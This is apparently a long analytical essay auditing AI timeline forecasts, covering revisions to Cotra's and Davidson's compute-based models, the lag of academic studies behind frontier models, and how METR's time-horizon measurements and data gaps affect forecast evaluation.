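Cotra listed the correction to the price of computation last, but it still matters. In the medium-horizon example from the audit of her model, a nearly tenfold increase in computation per dollar moves the year a developer could afford the training run from 2043 to about 2040. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms, with no ceiling, would have moved it to 2032, but Cotra did not change the measured rate of that progress.

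Some of the new evidence pointed towards later dates. The Chinchilla result meant that a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need 1,000 times as much data, instead of the roughly 250 times Cotra had assumed. She was also surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, though OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months later.

### Forecasters, models and readers

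An outdated assumption can stay in a published model after the forecaster has dropped it, because nobody has the job of replacing it. From August 2022 Cotra expected 2040, but her 2020 spreadsheet still gave a median of about 2050. Davidson's interactive model likewise still used its original growth rates when Crox reran it.

Readers can keep a forecast in circulation even longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, published a few months before Cotra's update, gave the original model's 10% chance by 2031 and 50% chance by 2052. People who find that article today will get the old dates unless they look for newer ones. Corrections also lose detail as they spread. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced the new median the day after Cotra published it. A commenter suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that readers wouldn't think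 they were safe until 2040.

Clear cases of governments relying on superseded AI forecasts are hard to find. The closest institutional example is a 2026 RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, written mainly for American policymakers. Its summary gives the 2023 survey's median of 2047 as the latest result from a large survey. That was correct, but the survey answers were more than two years old. The same paragraph adds that prediction markets and compute-based models pointed to the 2030s, so few readers would take 2047 as the current consensus.

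The report similarly notes that later work moved Cotra's 2050 median much earlier. However, it cites her 2022 post for updates based on faster algorithmic progress, and that post contains no newly measured rate. A reader could easily conclude that Cotra had corrected the error years before the rerun.

Language models may become another way for old dates to spread. They wrote most of the first draft of RAND's report, and human reviewers found that drafts sometimes contained outdated information. The years of discussion in a model's training data probably mention the 2050 date far more often than its correction. Sarma and colleagues checked the drafts against the original sources, but not every organisation will do this.

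Even a careful report can be out of date by the time it is published. Four companies released new leading models within 25 days while RAND was writing its report. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of that year.

### Academic tests of outdated models

People who rely on academic studies of AI often read about models that better ones have already replaced. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in those studies trail the best available. They searched the scholarly database OpenAlex for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model", and found 112,303. They used a language model to pick out the 18,574 that tested a named AI model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

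The study generally compared the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the best model each paper tested with that of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, and it widened by about 4 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. At that rate, the best model in the median paper was about a year behind the best one available.

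The true gap may be much smaller, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months. But researchers who report the date may also be more careful about which model they test, so four months could be too low for the whole literature.

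Testing an old model does little harm if readers know which model was tested, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. In their invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode or web search, on medical diagnosis and write that language models fail at the task. A newspaper then reports that AI can't diagnose patients, and a doctor or regulator has little reason to doubt it.

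Gringras and Salahshoor's audit makes it plausible that academic papers help outdated views of AI persist, but nobody has shown that those papers led any forecaster to underestimate the pace of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't study forecasters, and they didn't test why researchers used older models or whether better models would have changed any paper's conclusion.

### Why did the assumptions last?

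The difficulty of rerunning models explains little of why wrong assumptions lasted. Large energy models are hard to rerun, but anyone could change the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet, and Crox reran Davidson's model without having built it. Deciding which numbers to trust takes more work. Cotra spent about fourteen months on her report, and updating it properly would have meant reviewing several new fields of research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions regularly check influential forecasting models against events, as researchers do in climate modelling.

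There is good evidence that measurement noise delayed some revisions. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, which it later raised, made progress in 2025 look slow. The AI Futures Project first estimated progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, then revised the figure to nearer 75% with more data. It was reasonable for forecasters to wait for better measurements in 2025. Noise is a weaker excuse for still assuming slow algorithmic progress after March 2024, when the old assumed rate was below even the bottom of a very wide uncertainty interval.

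Shared sources better explain why forecasters made the same mistake than why it lasted. Cotra took her rate mainly from one paper, and Davidson built on Cotra's model, so neither had a separate estimate that could have exposed the error. But when forecasters rely on the same sources, a correction can also reach all of them at once.

Cotra provides the most direct evidence that reputation affects forecasts. She wrote in 2022 that she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because a large change would make people think her original view had been less reasonable. She also described pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends expected AI soon and short timelines justified her choice of career. Her account suggests why a forecaster might be slow to change a forecast. The idea that forecasters avoid early dates for fear of sounding foolish is mostly conjecture. AI researchers who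 answer surveys don't have to defend their dates in public, yet they gave late ones too, and their median moved by 13 years between two surveys a year apart.

Secrecy delayed the evidence about AI's effect on research. METR's staff spent three months inside Anthropic before they reported on its pace, and several forecasters revised their dates within days. The companies' earlier descriptions had given some indication, but outsiders had good reason to distrust them. Secrecy can't explain the delays in revising assumptions about data or algorithmic progress, since researchers had published the contrary evidence.

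Some forecasters may simply pick a date for advanced AI that is comfortably far off. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of older predictions which found that people tend to expect it in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they are asked, though the data were limited. The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 fit this pattern, with medians of 18 years for Cotra, 20 for Davidson and 24 for the surveyed researchers. Many forecasts from late 2026 don't, as they put advanced AI only one to four years away. The earlier match could also be a coincidence, because the three forecasts used different definitions and two of them came from related models.

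Mistakes can also last because correcting them has little practical effect. Cotra wrote that her update should in theory have moved money from other causes to AI risk. In practice, her foundation already wanted to spend more on AI risk but was limited by the time needed to find and assess grants. When a ten-year change in a forecast barely affects a budget, nobody has much reason to recheck the model every few months. This explanation fits one funder well, but there is no evidence on how common it is.

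### Changed minds in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

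Patel says he changed his mind over three months of debating the question and watching AI improve in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. He also points to METR's findings at Anthropic, but METR published those only eight days before his essay, so they can't have started the change.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his earlier view that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. His new forecast relies on AI automating AI research, which would then produce much better systems. Cotra made a similar change in 2022, when she decided that AI could transform the world before it learned as efficiently as people. The argument had therefore been public for four years, but the results in mathematics that helped persuade Patel were new.

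In November 2026, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That month, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Croxton attributes this to AI speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

These revisions are not fully independent. Mowshowitz writes that many people, including the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, reconsidered their timelines in response to METR's report. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also helped Patel research and write his essay. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, several of the new dates are probably too early.

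A late forecast doesn't have to come from an outdated assumption. Ege Erdil co-wrote the study that contradicted Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, yet his median for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026), who introduces Erdil's debate with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also reports that Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

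## How far can these audits be trusted?

Most timeline forecasts have no outcome yet. An audit can score their inputs and any probabilities whose dates have passed, but not their median dates.

### What one outcome can show

Cotra's original model gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, so an arrival in 2030 would count against the model only in comparison with a forecast that had given a higher probability. If a rival forecast had given 50%, the arrival would favour the rival by 5 to 1, and someone who had trusted the two equally would then put only 17% on Cotra's model. If the rival had given 15%, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1, which is only weak evidence against Cotra's model.

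Several failed forecasts are stronger evidence if they failed independently. Three unrelated events that each had a 10% chance will all happen only one time in a thousand. But if three forecasters took their rate of algorithmic progress from the same paper, one mistake could make all three wrong, and the chance of that could be close to 10%. We would learn little about forecasters in general from their joint failure, but it could be strong evidence against the shared rate, especially if similar models with a different rate did better. Kokotajlo's version of Cotra's spreadsheet allows a rare comparison of this kind, though he changed several inputs at once.

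Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they treat as independent methods. I think these methods are less independent than that, because people who answer surveys or trade in prediction markets can read the published models, and many of them have seen the same METR graph of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

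It may never be clear whether some forecasts came true. METR (2026) warns that it hasn't precisely defined the range of tasks its tests represent, so reasonable people could extend the tests to longer tasks in different ways and find quite different trends. For example, its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether AI had reached a one-month time horizon, even after watching it work for a month.

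### Seven systems out of 62

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones, but the public data couldn't support a forecast, so Costa audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and evidence published up to 12 August 2026. Of the 62, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and 27 are closed.

| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
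|---|---|---|
| Training compute known or estimated | 7 | 36 |
| No estimate of training compute | 19 | 0 |

All 35 open-weight systems have a compute figure, but none has a time horizon from METR. The closed systems have the reverse problem, as 19 of the 27 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

Without compute figures for recent models, an auditor can't tell how much of the error in a forecast of 2026 time horizons came from misjudging compute and how much from misjudging algorithms. Costa points out that the seven complete cases cluster in time, and that a line fitted through them can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of algorithms, data or the effort used for each answer. The missing figures also aren't missing at random, because they belong to the newest closed models. Epoch AI has estimated some models' compute from their benchmark scores, but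 using those estimates to test how scores depend on compute would be circular.

Whitfill and colleagues partly got around the problem. From their results for two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they worked out how much effective compute must have grown to produce METR's trend. They divided this by the growth in training compute, which left algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold estimate of Ho and colleagues. Unlike Ho's 2024 figure, theirs includes post-training. But it assumes that closed models respond to compute as these open models do, and they advise caution about that assumption.

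The other gap is that most of the measurements come from one source. Of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's record, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six come from peer-reviewed publications. Sixteen sources appear at least once, but by a standard index of concentration the record is only as varied as one with 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's human completion times are too long, all 52 measurements are too high, and there is no second programme of similar length to check them against.

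The 73% probably overstates METR's share somewhat. Costa's record has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for exactly 52 measurements. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. Costa also chose the systems for a particular analysis and doesn't present them as a census, so neither percentage describes AI research as a whole. METR says it may skip some models or measure them late because its capacity is limited, so others have good reason to measure them too.

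Companies also withhold evidence deliberately. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the October report to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but the redactions prevent later auditors from checking the estimate behind many of November's revised forecasts.

### How a new test can look like faster progress

When METR replaced its original task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of some older models. Costa compared the old and new estimates for seven systems. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the line relating them was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

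A slope of 1.206 means that one doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. If a model's horizon is four times its predecessor's on the old tasks, it will be about 5.3 times as long on the new ones, although neither model has changed. With a slope of 1, the new tasks would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and not changed the doubling time.

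Dividing METR's old doubling times by 1.206 therefore shows how much of the apparent acceleration came from the new test.

| Models | Old tasks | Old figure divided by 1.206 | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 137 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 90 days | 89 days |

The change of test accounts for most of the difference in both rows, but some readers took the difference as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, said the most relevant news was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster". However, METR considers the new suite an improvement, so the old one may have understated progress. The assumption of a seven-month doubling time would have failed on either suite, because the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024.

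The slope also depends heavily on two old models, both versions of GPT-4. A line through the old and new horizons of all seven models in METR's January announcement has a slope of about 1.26, but leaving out the two GPT-4 versions reduces it to about 1.03. Both had horizons under ten minutes, within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. In that range, a small change in how many tasks a model solves can change its horizon a lot. So the new suite mostly changed the gap between GPT-4 and later models, and gives much less evidence about the pace among the later ones.

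Seven systems are too few to detect a modest distortion. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November need a similar comparison. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI will stay the same for longer tasks.

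Similarly, the apparent pace of progress on benchmarks scored in percentages can depend on the scale used. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 in percentage points, which looks like faster progress. On a scale based on the odds of a right answer, the slope was 0.98, which looks like an unchanged pace.

One check is to look for acceleration on tests that METR doesn't run. Epoch AI found none on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, where models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to tell whether the pace changed.

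### The observed values change too

Many of the "observed" values in an audit of AI forecasts are estimates, and researchers revise them. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Other choices change the estimates more. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes lowers the 12-hour estimate to 9 hours, even though the model would have performed better. This happens because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve less steep, and a less steep curve predicts more success on long tasks.

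Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried reduce the 50% horizons of recent models. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, so the estimates aren't clearly biased in one direction.

Population forecasters have the same problem on a smaller scale. The National Research Council found that forecasts had errors even in their starting year, because demographers later revised the data. In Africa and the Middle East these errors averaged 5%, the same as the worldwide average error for forecasts five years ahead. By comparison, METR's estimate of the time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when it used new tasks.

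Such revisions matter less for a distant date than they seem to, because the difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the latest rate. They matter more for a forecast with a fixed date. A prediction of a ten-hour horizon for February 2026 was too low by the 12-hour estimate but too high by the other.

### Would another rate of algorithmic progress change the verdict?

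The audit of compute-based models relied on an observed threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four published estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The combined figure is weighted mostly toward the compute needed to run models, so it doesn't measure training efficiency alone.

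The table shows whether the ranking of causes stays the same under other growth rates. The second column uses the growth figures from Astral Codex Ten. The last two columns start from Crox's rerun of Davidson's model and lengthen or shorten the waits from 2023 in proportion to the growth of effective compute.

| Observed algorithmic progress | Algorithms' share of the gap in growth rates | Years due to all growth rates | Years due to the compute requirement |
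|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 36% | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 72% | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| 3-fold (used in the rerun) | 77% | 4 | 7 |
| 7.5-fold | 87% | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 89% | 6.9 | 6.0 |

If algorithms improve by more than about 1.7-fold a year, they explain more of the gap in growth rates than physical compute does. Most published estimates are higher than that, but the small-model experiments gave 1.57. The compute requirement remains a bigger cause than algorithms alone throughout Tadepalli's range. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the two would be about equal.

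These figures are rough, because growth in Davidson's model isn't steady and Crox used the threefold rate to estimate the new requirement. The ranking also depends more on that requirement than on any measured rate. In Crox's conservative scenario, the requirement is only ten times lower than Davidson's, which would save at most about two and a half years at the growth Davidson's model projected. The growth rates would then be the main cause. So the finding that the requirement mattered most rests on a judgement that nobody has been able to check.

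### Famous forecasts and hindsight

Auditors tend to choose famous forecasts, and a forecast can become famous because it was badly wrong. Suppose 18 of 20 failed forecasts and 72 of 80 successful ones assumed that a trend would continue. The assumption appears in 90% of both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them, but an auditor who reads only the failures could blame the assumption. This is a risk with AI, where extending a trend produced some of the worst forecasts of compute but matched or beat the forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

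Openness also affects which forecasts get audited. Cotra and Davidson published their inputs, so anyone can find their mistakes. A survey respondent who answered 2060 without explanation may have made worse mistakes, but auditors have no reasoning to check.

An audit's findings also depend on when it is done. In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5's first time-horizon estimate made the fastest forecasts look wrong, but a year later the slow ones looked worse.

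Hindsight can also make a failed assumption look more central than it did at the time. Roodman, Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist all mainly criticised parts of Cotra's model other than algorithmic progress, which now seems the obvious weak point. Cotra did warn readers about the estimate of algorithmic progress, but few people would now remember the warning if algorithms had improved as slowly as Cotra assumed.

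It is better to rank the assumptions by how much they affect the forecast before the outcome is known. Tadepalli does this for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In 200,000 runs of a model, with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Knowing how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none. If the forecast fails, an auditor can compare the cause of the failure with this ranking.

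### What a fairer sample would need

A fairer audit would choose its forecasts by a written rule, such as every forecast from 2018 to 2023 that gives both a date and its inputs. It would include obscure forecasts and accurate ones, and group those that took an input from the same source. Before looking at what happened, the auditor would work out how much each input could change the forecast and choose which version of the observed data to use. EIA's retrospectives already cover successive editions of its outlook, accurate or not. In AI, forecasting tournaments come closest because the organisers choose the questions beforehand, but the tournaments mostly test short-range forecasts.

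Forecasters could make these audits easier. Costa asks them to state exactly what they are predicting, which version of a benchmark will decide it, and what tools and computing budget the AI may use. They should also say which of their sources depend on each other and fix the scoring method in advance.

Better measurements would help too. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. Their training compute is usually known, so measuring their time horizons would supply many of the missing pairs of compute and time horizon, though open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Retesting the same models would also help link each new test to the last. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep testing it.
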